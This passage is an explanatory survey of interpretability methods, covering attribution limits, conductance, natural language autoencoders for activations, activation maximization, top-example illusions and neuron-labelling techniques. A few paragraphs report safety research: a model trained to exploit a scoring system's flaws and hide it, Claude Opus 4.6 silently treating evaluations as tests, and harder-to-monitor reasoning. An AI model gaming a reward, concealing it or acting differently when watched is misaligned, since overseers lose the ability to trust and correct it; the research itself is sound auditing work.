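Increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it, although people often assume otherwise. In the exclusive-or example, both inputs score zero at (1, 1), but switching either one off changes the output from 0 to 1. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. They cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is invalid under their theorem.

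The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet these conditions. Someone might use such a score to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a particular input, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls. For a sufficiently flexible class of models, the guaranteed rate of true positives can never exceed the rate of false positives, so using the score is guaranteed to do no better than random guessing in the worst case.

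A model with one feature shows how this happens. Suppose the baseline is x = 0 and the applicant's value is x = 1. Model f outputs x. Model g's output rises steeply to 1.6 at x = 0.4, then falls steadily, reaching 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 for the applicant, so by completeness x gets a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from the applicant's value would raise the output of f and lower the output of g. The score reflects the total change in output from the baseline, whereas the applicant needs to know how the output would respond to a small change from x = 1.

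Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether their worst-case theorem matters for the networks people actually train. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to chance.

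They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a model reacts to small changes in ten watermark pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the model's output can't change too abruptly. This takes a lot of compute but is dependable. Attribution scores still correctly divide up the difference from a baseline, as they are defined to do, but few users want to know how that difference is divided.

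### Conductance, a bridge from inputs to neurons

Attribution methods can also score neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues define the conductance of a neuron h as the part of integrated gradients that flows through it:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

with the gradients taken at each point on the line from baseline to input. The formula splits each input's score among the neurons of a layer. For network A at (1, 1), the split looks like this:

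| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Conductance | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Each row sums to the integrated gradient of an input, and each column sums to the conductance of a neuron. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes this arrangement in general form. In network B every entry is zero, so conductance distinguishes contributions that cancel from the absence of any contribution, which the input scores do not.

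Adding up (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂h/∂xᵢ over the inputs gives the rate at which h changes along the line. Conductance is therefore the sum of small changes in the neuron's activation, each multiplied by how sensitive the output is to the neuron at that point. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives this equivalence, which means the gradient of every neuron with respect to every pixel no longer has to be calculated. Dhamdhere and colleagues had limited one experiment to 100 photographs because the original calculation was so slow.

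In that experiment, Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked the channels of an ImageNet classifier by conductance and removed the highest-ranked ones. On average, removing 3.7 channels changed the predicted label. They also removed channels one at a time and checked how well several measures correlated with the drop in score. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance but only 0.07 for the size of the activation, so a neuron that fires strongly on an image may have almost nothing to do with how the image is classified. Multiplying the activation by its gradient gave a correlation of 0.92, but the researchers point out that removing a single channel is much like measuring a gradient, which favors that method.

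Conductance measures how much each neuron mattered for an output, but not what the neuron responds to. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to look at photographs to see that one influential channel responded to glare and another to the color red. Conductance also depends on the baseline, as integrated gradients does. B's neurons score zero at (1, 1), yet if x2 dropped to 0, h1 would fire and change the output.

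### Translating a whole activation vector into text

For language models, the newest coarse approach describes a whole activation vector in prose, without using input scores or individual neurons. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models as a pair. The first takes the residual-stream vector for one token of a target model and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the vector accurately, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. Both models start as copies of the target and are first trained on summaries of ordinary text, because some runs without this step degenerated into garbled writing.

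The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second model does no better than always predicting the average vector and 1 if it rebuilds every vector perfectly. The finished pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text leaves out a good part of each vector.

The method is most useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The generated descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and in one case before any plausible clue, such as the word "vodka", had appeared in the prompt. These descriptions led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A probe for "the user is Russian" might have found the same signal, but someone would have had to think of testing for that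 first.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the residual stream. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house".

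The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are right more often than specifics, and so are claims that recur at neighboring tokens. A harder problem is that the model writing the description is itself a powerful language model and may add a plausible inference that isn't in the vector. A linear probe is much less able to add information this way. The descriptions also don't explain how the network computes anything. A perfect description of network A's hidden activations at (1, 1) might be "both inputs are on", but it would not mention that the output subtracts twice the second neuron. In a transformer, many neurons and attention heads contribute to the vector, and the description doesn't show what each one contributed.

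Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate, so describing every token of a transcript is impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens. The method still did well in an audit of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a scoring system and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with access to the descriptions could trace the behavior to its cause without seeing any training data, which agents with a sparse autoencoder trained on similar generic text could not do reliably. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from later layers never mentioned the scoring system.

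### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved toward tools of this kind. For years the team's main aim was to understand networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now favors work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

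Part of the reason is that developers can rely less on reading what a model writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined sixteen safety and capability tests. On seven of them, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that the model was treating the task as a test without saying so in its written responses. The other reason is that investigators need to know what led a model to act as it did after real incidents, including cyberattacks on actual people and systems.

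Anthropic now runs production monitors based on text-producing tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier. Both decisions are good evidence about which methods help with urgent work, but weaker evidence about whether neurons are meaningful. An investigator who has to explain one transcript by next week would choose a quick reading of the whole vector even if every neuron had a clear role.

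### Matching the question to the level

The Google DeepMind team recommends starting with the simplest method that might work and adding complexity only after it fails, which is sensible here too. To learn whether Dalal and colleagues' network relies on crosswalks to recognize streets, someone could first paint the crosswalks out of some photographs and check whether the network still recognizes the streets. They would need to examine neuron 1 only if they wanted to know how the network gets from the crosswalk to its answer.

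| Question | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Which part of this input might have mattered? | Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM or LIME, then change that part and rerun the model |
| How much of the difference from a baseline does each feature account for? | SHAP or integrated gradients |
| Would changing this feature change the output? | Change it and rerun the model |
| Can a simple rule read this property from a layer? | Linear probe |
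| Is a class score sensitive to a concept I have examples of? | TCAV, with several retrained classifiers |
| What might the model be representing here, when I have no hypothesis? | Natural language autoencoder, then an independent check |
| Which neurons carried this output? | Conductance, then remove those neurons |
| How does the network compute this, and what would break if one part failed? | Individual neurons and their connections |

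## Collecting the inputs that make a neuron fire

A study of a single neuron usually starts with a search for inputs that make it fire. Researchers can look through existing images or texts, or they can build an input from scratch by adjusting it until the activation is high. A person or another model then uses these examples to write a label or description. If the examples are unrepresentative, the description will probably be wrong however carefully someone writes it.

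### Sampling from a probe dataset

Researchers run a set of images or texts, called the probe dataset, through the network. They record the neuron's activation on every input and the image location or text token where it occurred. They then plot the distribution of activations and choose examples from several parts of it. Looking only at the top ten or so is quick but risky, so it is better to also include random inputs from lower ranges, such as a few from each of ten equal intervals between zero and the maximum.

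*Curve Detectors* describes a neuron in an image network that fires in 11% of cases. The images that activate it most contain clear curves. Imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or at the wrong angle, activate it weakly, and images for which the neuron's weighted sum is near zero tend to contain straight lines. Someone who saw only the top images would learn that the neuron responds to a certain curve, but not that its activation falls gradually as the shape gets less like that curve.

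The distribution can also help researchers decide whether a neuron is worth describing. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations (the value that 99% of images fall below) by the median. A neuron with a 99th percentile of 6 and a median of 0.5 has a ratio of 12, so it responds to some images far more than to most. With a median of 4, the ratio would be only 1.5, and the top images might have little in common. The ratio is undefined for neurons with a median activation of zero, such as the curve neuron, which is silent in 89% of cases.

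Even with good examples, someone has to work out what they have in common. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that only part of each input may be driving the activation, and that it is hard to tell which part by looking. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give the example of a neuron that fires on a picture of a bird on a branch and could be responding to either. Ji and colleagues crop each of a neuron's top 20 images to the region with the highest activation and group similar crops, so a neuron that responds strongly to two kinds of input gets two groups. Cropping only partly solves the problem, because a neuron deep in the network takes in a wide area of the picture and the crop may contain both the bird and the branch.

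### How the choices change the examples

A search for the inputs that most activate a neuron can only find inputs that are in the dataset. If a neuron responds to crosswalks and the dataset has none, some other image will still rank first, perhaps one of a striped awning, and the ranking doesn't show that a better match exists.

A threshold for "firing" can depend heavily on a few inputs. Dalal and colleagues set theirs at 80% of a neuron's highest activation, which was 10.90 for neuron 1, so its threshold was 8.72. One additional photograph with an activation of 15 would have raised the threshold to 12, and none of the original photographs would have passed. A percentile threshold is less sensitive to outliers, but it always selects the same share of the inputs, even for a neuron that responds to nothing in the dataset.

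Pooling, which reduces an activation map to its maximum or its average, also affects which images rank highest. Suppose a map has nine positions. One photograph produces an activation of 9 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, while another produces 3 everywhere. The first photograph ranks higher by maximum (9 against 3) but lower by average (1 against 3). Ranking by maximum therefore favors small, well-matched objects, and ranking by average favors textures and repeated patterns. In a language model, averaging over a long passage could hide a neuron's response to a single word.

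For a neuron with two poles, researchers need a separate set of examples from each end of the distribution. A list of neuron 2760's highest activations, for example, would miss the texts on which it promotes "John", because those texts lie at its negative pole.

### Building an input from scratch

Erhan and colleagues called the other approach activation maximization. People also call it feature visualization, since the result is usually a picture. It looks for the input

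x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where argmax means "the x that makes this as large as possible". Here a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty called the regularizer, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search starts from an image of random noise, computes the activation's gradient for each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps:

x ← x + ε × (∂a/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x)

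The researcher chooses a small step size ε, and the search repeats this step until the activation stops rising much. This is the same kind of calculation that trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

We can work through the search using the earlier neuron, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −1. Let a(x) be the weighted sum before ReLU, because ReLU's gradient is zero whenever the neuron outputs zero, and the search would get stuck there. Let R(x) be the sum of the squared inputs, and set λ and ε to 0.5. For simplicity, the search starts from zeros instead of noise.

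| Step | x | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 1 | (1, −0.5, 0.25) | 1.63 |
| 2 | (1.5, −0.75, 0.375) | 2.94 |
| Limit | (2, −1, 0.5) | 4.25 |

The search settles on the neuron's weights, which are the template the neuron matches. Without the penalty, it would never settle, because scaling up the input always raises the sum. Erhan and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the image to a fixed norm after every step.

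For a neuron that reads the pixels directly, the search only recovers the neuron's weights, which can be inspected without it. The search is more useful deeper in the network, where a neuron's weights apply to the activations of other neurons and don't form a picture. Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine random starting images per neuron, in networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of photographs. They were surprised that most starting points led to roughly the same pattern. This agreement doesn't prove that a neuron has only one preferred input. Nguyen and colleagues describe a neuron that responded to both human and lion faces, and they warn that searches from different starting images often converge on similar results even when a neuron responds to several distinct things.

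### Why the images look like noise without a regularizer

In a real image network, limiting the overall size of the input is not enough. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows that an unregularized search produces an image full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activate the neuron. A modest color photograph contains more than 100,000 numbers, and the search can adjust each one separately. Many tiny changes can add up to a large activation, and nothing in the formula favors similar values in neighboring pixels. The network's design also contributes. Many image networks shrink the picture between layers by skipping positions or merging them, which makes the gradient larger at some pixels than at others, in a checkerboard pattern. Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand the rest of the cause.

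The noise is a real preferred input in that it makes the neuron fire. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks assigned images resembling white noise to ordinary object categories with 99.99% confidence. We can learn something about the network from such images, but very little about what the neuron does on photographs. The regularizer steers the search toward images that a person can interpret.

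One common regularizer is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighboring pixels. A row of pixels with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the penalty favors the smoother row. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. Both methods also discourage real edges, which many neurons respond to.

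Olah and colleagues also shift, rotate and rescale the image by small random amounts before each step. This favors shapes that still activate the neuron when the image moves, such as the outline of a dog's head, over patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a second network, trained to generate realistic images, can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it may be unclear whether a detail came from the neuron or the generator.

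Researchers have to choose between weak regularization, which leaves images hard to read, and strong regularization, which can add features the neuron doesn't respond to. But a synthetic image can separate what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it in photographs. For example, if a neuron responds to birds but not branches, optimizing an image to activate it doesn't favor adding branches.

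A single synthetic image can also make a neuron seem more specific than it is. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better guess. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported that guess, including one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. For another neuron, the same method produced cats, foxes and cars, which no single description of a texture or object would cover.

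### Which pictures help people predict a neuron

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much these pictures help people. Participants saw reference images for one channel of Inception V1, the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. The references were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method. Some strongly activated the channel and others activated it least. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs would strongly activate the channel.

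In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Guessing would give 50%, and people with no references did little better. If we assume that participants either knew the answer or guessed, knowing it on a share p of trials gives an accuracy of p + (1 − p)/2, so they knew the answer on 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. When they answered correctly, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

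A second experiment, with 23 participants, found a larger gap, 91% against 72%. Experts did no better than laypeople. With a single strongly activating reference image, participants scored 73% if it was a photograph and 64% if it was synthetic. Accuracy tended to improve when they saw nine references instead of one, and when they saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones. It is therefore worth including weakly activating images even for a ReLU neuron, whose activation is never negative.

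Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the right test because researchers mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. The more serious limitation is that the photographs in each pair came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. Borowski and colleagues made the task easy on purpose to find out how much the pictures could help at best.

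### Larger image networks are no easier to interpret

Neurons in a larger network might be easier to interpret, since the network has more of them to divide its concepts among. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) ran the same task on 767 units from nine image networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online workers. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

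With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on average, and the differences between networks were small. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network. These results are good evidence that neurons don't become clearer just because a network is more accurate or trained on more data, at least over this range of sizes. But the largest of these networks is small by current standards, and the study didn't include language models.

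Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same extreme references but chose less extreme test photographs, starting at the 99th percentile, which still activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of images do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic images. It fell further with test photographs at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Neurons that people found easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one.

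They considered whether the milder images might belong to a separate group with its own cause, which would make the harder task unfair. They thought this unlikely because the activations tapered off smoothly, with no second peak. But two kinds of input can produce overlapping ranges of activations, so this isn't conclusive. Under either explanation, people who have studied only the top examples can recognize other extreme ones but may still know little about the neuron's ordinary behavior. How much this matters depends partly on what weak activations do, and evidence from language models suggests that strong ones matter most.

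### One neuron with three apparent meanings

In text, the top examples from one dataset can suggest a convincing meaning that disappears when the dataset changes. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an older language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about historical events and began with dates. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

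Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also both found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions in the same space, so finding a pattern was no evidence that the neuron itself was special. Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

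Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, and sentences close together tend to have similar content. A neuron's top ten sentences from a dataset lie at one edge of that region and are often near each other, so they may share a topic even if the neuron doesn't track it. Another dataset's region has different sentences at its edge. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since some annotators found them much more often than others did.

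Some directions did have a stable relationship to the text. Within any one dataset, 23% to 30% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation increased. About 1.7% of pairs would show this by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, but that is still far more than would do so by chance. Such trends are hard to find from a list of ten sentences because each sentence involves many concepts.

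The study's "neurons" were coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a whole sentence, not hidden units of an MLP block, which have a privileged basis. The result is therefore a stronger argument against trusting top examples from one dataset than against interpreting MLP neurons.

The main safeguard is to collect top examples separately from several datasets and keep only an interpretation that fits all of them. If the datasets are merged into one list, one of them may supply all the top examples. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checks for this by counting how many parts of The Pile, a large and varied collection of text, contributed to each set of top prompts. Every set drew on at least two. This is a weak check, but it would catch a neuron whose examples all came from, say, computer code. Annotators should also judge random sentences and random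 directions without knowing which items are random, so that researchers can see how often people find patterns in them.

### Synthetic images that show the wrong thing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a unit's synthetic image has nothing to do with its response to photographs. Their first method uses the fact that a search passes only through unnatural images, from the initial noise to the finished picture. They trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from such a search. They then combined it with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. With k as a very large number, the circuit amounts to

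A = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − kE)

If F is 3, D is 5 and k is 100, then on a photograph A = ReLU(3) + ReLU(−95) = 3, the feather unit's activation. During a search, E is 0 and A = ReLU(−97) + ReLU(5) = 5, the donut unit's activation. Activation maximization on A therefore produces an image of a donut, although A does not respond to donuts in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 with a circuit like this, and its accuracy on the standard ImageNet test fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could make a unit's synthetic image look like another unit's, or like the Mona Lisa. A second method, which needed no classifier, added units that stay inactive on photographs but switch on at the much higher activations that a search reaches. All 512 units in one layer of another network then had nearly identical synthetic images, and the network's accuracy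 didn't change.

These results require someone to tamper with the network, so they matter most to an auditor examining a model that another company trained. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception V1. In each layer, they compared the activations caused by a synthetic image for a class, such as "cat", with those caused by real photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the network and became more similar to the photographs only in the last third. The network thus reaches a high "cat" output for the synthetic image largely through different processing than it uses for photographs, so the image is a poor guide to how the network recognizes cats.

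The inputs that activate a neuron most and least also don't determine how it responds to other inputs. For example, two neurons could each take one input x between 0 and 1. The first neuron's activation rises slowly to 0.1 at x = 0.9, then steeply to 1. The second's rises steeply to 0.9 at x = 0.1, then slowly to 1. Both are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, so a search for their extremes gives identical results, but at x = 0.5 their activations are about 0.06 and 0.94. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations isn't enough to guarantee that someone can tell even whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, and Borowski and colleagues' participants did get useful information from synthetic images. But it fits with how badly people did when the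 test photographs were less extreme.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at dataset examples as well. They also propose their layer-by-layer comparison as a test for new visualization methods. A simple way to check a single suspicious neuron is to collect photographs of whatever its synthetic image seems to show and record its activations. The fake donut unit would fail this check because it wouldn't fire on photographs of donuts. Dataset examples don't fully protect against deliberate deception, since people can manipulate a network to change those too.

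## Naming a neuron in an image network

A person can often suggest a name for a neuron after seeing enough pictures that activate it. But image networks have thousands of neurons, so researchers have developed methods that suggest names automatically. Each method compares the neuron's activations with something already linked to words, such as photographs with hand-labeled regions or a model trained on captioned images. This source limits which names the method can find.

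### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared where a neuron fires in a picture with where people had marked a concept. They merged several existing datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

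To label a neuron, they run every Broden image through the network and collect the neuron's activation maps. They find the threshold that only 0.5% of all positions in those maps exceed, so each neuron has its own threshold. They then enlarge each map to the size of the labeled image and count a pixel as active if the enlarged map reaches the threshold there. Finally, they compare the active pixels with those of each concept, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

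IoU = (pixels that are both active and labeled) / (pixels that are active, labeled or both)

Suppose that over the whole dataset a neuron has 400 active pixels, people labeled 500 pixels as crosswalk, and 150 pixels are in both groups. Then 400 + 500 − 150 = 750 pixels are in at least one group, and the IoU is 150/750 = 0.2. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

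This cutoff is low. In the example, an overlap of 35 pixels would be enough, so the neuron could count as a "crosswalk" detector with more than 90% of its active pixels outside crosswalks. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change how many neurons get a label but not which networks have more of them. The cutoff is therefore good enough for comparing networks but is weak support for any single label. The activation threshold also prevents neurons for very common concepts from getting the right label. If a concept covers 20% of all pixels and a neuron is active on only 0.5%, their IoU can't exceed about 0.025, even if the neuron fires nowhere else.

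Bau and colleagues also asked online workers whether the labels described the image patches that activated each neuron most. They tested an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes and included only neurons that people had already interpreted. In the last convolutional layer, workers approved 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they approved 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden had too few suitable words for simple colors and textures. Human and automatic labels sometimes described the same pattern differently. For example, a human annotator labeled one neuron in the fourth layer "horizontal lines", but its Network Dissection label was "crosswalk".

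### What happens when the neurons are mixed

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to test whether individual neurons are more meaningful than other directions in a layer. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis was a weighted mixture of all the neurons. When they labeled the new axes in the same way, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

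The rotation removes no information, because the next layer can reverse it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks in a longer study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, and found a drop in both. When they retrained AlexNet's later layers, accuracy was 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so the later layers can learn to use either.

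If recognizable concepts lay along most directions, mixing the neurons would have produced about as many detectors as before. The loss of detectors is good evidence that training aligned many concepts with individual neurons, as expected from the argument for a privileged basis. The result also differs from what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT's sentence vectors, where random directions seemed as meaningful as the original coordinates. But Bau and colleagues compared neurons only with random mixtures, so some carefully chosen set of directions might match concepts better than the neurons do.

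The number of detectors also depends on training choices that barely affect accuracy. Adding batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training, left AlexNet's accuracy at about 50% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. Tripling the number of neurons in the last convolutional layer produced many more detectors at nearly the same accuracy. Detectors also depend on the task the network is trained for. A network that learned to add color to gray photographs had almost no color detectors, presumably because its input contained no color.

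A neuron's label may become wrong if the network is trained further. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on objects and retrained it on scenes. About 54% of the neurons in its last convolutional layer kept their labels. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

### Logical combinations of concepts

A single word is often too broad or too narrow to name a neuron. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the 0.5% threshold and the IoU score but searched for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For one neuron they found the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

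Suppose the 500 labeled pixels in the earlier example are water and 200 of them are blue, including only 10 of the 150 on which the neuron is active. "Water AND NOT blue" then covers 300 pixels, and the neuron is active on 140 of them, which raises the IoU from 0.2 to 140/560 = 0.25. If there are also 100 pixels of non-blue river and the neuron is active on 60 of them, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" has an IoU of 200/600 = 0.33.

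There are too many formulas to try them all. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Mu and Andreas instead used a beam search, which repeatedly extends each of the ten best formulas by one concept and keeps the ten best results. This can miss the best formula if its first few concepts score poorly without the rest.

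Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. Mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas with up to ten concepts, and gains beyond that length were small. Some increase is inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas can still choose a short one. Part of the gain may also come from fitting quirks of the images used. Even at length ten, most pixels in either the neuron's active region or the formula's labeled region were not in both.

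Longer formulas are also harder to read. Network Dissection labeled neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts reached 0.12, and one of ten reached 0.17. The ten-concept formula included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, among others, and excluded football fields. A reader would probably summarize it as "sports fields", which is more useful than "bullring" but leaves out the exception that helped raise the score.

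Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% fired for at least some unrelated things. Making this judgment requires looking at the images as well as the formula. The images for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all contain vertical rails, but Broden doesn't label that concept, so the formula looks like a random list.

The formulas did help the researchers predict mistakes. The neuron for non-blue water contributed strongly to the classification "swimming hole", which suggested that the color of the water might matter. When the researchers made the water in a photograph blue, the network changed its classification to "grotto", as did several other networks.

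### Concept induction

Both methods need images with labeled regions, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that compositional explanations apply mainly to convolutional neurons. A dense neuron has no activation map to compare with a region. For the 64 dense neurons in their scene classifier, Dalal and colleagues used concept induction, which needs only a list of the objects in each image.

The method first splits the images into two groups. The positive images activate the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative ones to at most 20%. It leaves out the images in between.

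The next step is to find a class of things that appears in the positive images and not in the negative ones. The classes come from a hierarchy of about two million categories based on Wikipedia. Dalal and colleagues link each image to the hierarchy by matching the name of each object in it, such as "door", to a category with exactly the same name. A program called ECII then searches for a class that separates the two groups of images. It uses description logic, a formal language for defining classes and reasoning about which things belong to them. A class can also combine categories, such as images with both a road and a car.

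ECII ranks the classes by coverage:

coverage = (positive images in the class + negative images outside it) / (all positive and negative images)

If 38 of 40 positive images contain a crosswalk and 158 of 160 negative ones don't, the coverage is (38 + 158)/200 = 0.98. A high coverage means less when one group is much larger than the other. With 10 positive and 990 negative images, a class that contains none of them has a coverage of 0.99.

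Dalal and colleagues therefore treat the top class as a hypothesis and test it on new images. They search Google Images for the label and collect up to 200 results. They run 80% of these through the network and count the label as confirmed if at least 80% of those activate the neuron. They use the remaining images for a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the neuron's activations on images fetched under its own label tend to rank higher than its activations on images fetched under other labels, beyond what chance would explain.

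They confirmed labels for 20 of the 64 neurons, and 19 of those also passed the rank test at the 5% level. The exception was neuron 0, labeled "building". About 81% of building images activated it, but so did 73% of other images. The search step was a poor guide to which labels would be confirmed. Every neuron that fired at all had a label with coverage above 0.96. Neuron 58's label, "plank, casserole", had a coverage of 0.998, but fewer than 4% of the images fetched for it activated the neuron. For neuron 1, the third-ranked class, "bushes, bush", had a coverage of 0.993, compared with 0.994 for "cross_walk".

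The activation rates also seem to measure something weaker than the paper describes. Dalal and colleagues say they count an image as activating a neuron if it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum, a threshold of 8.72 for neuron 1, and they report that 43 of that neuron's last 47 crosswalk images did so. The average activation over all 47 would then be at least 7.98, but they report 4.17. The figures make sense if they counted any activation above zero. In every row of their results, the median activation on other labels' images is zero exactly when fewer than half of those images count as activating the neuron. So the 165 of 186 crosswalk images in the confirmation step probably produced some activation in neuron 1, but not necessarily a strong one. The rank test is better evidence for the labels because it uses the activations themselves.

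Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network (InceptionV3) and scene collection (SUN2012). They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 dense neurons, and 29 of these passed the rank test. The three that failed were labeled "cars", "plant" and "field". The published medians and activation rates are related in the same way as in the earlier study, so these rates probably also count any activation above zero.

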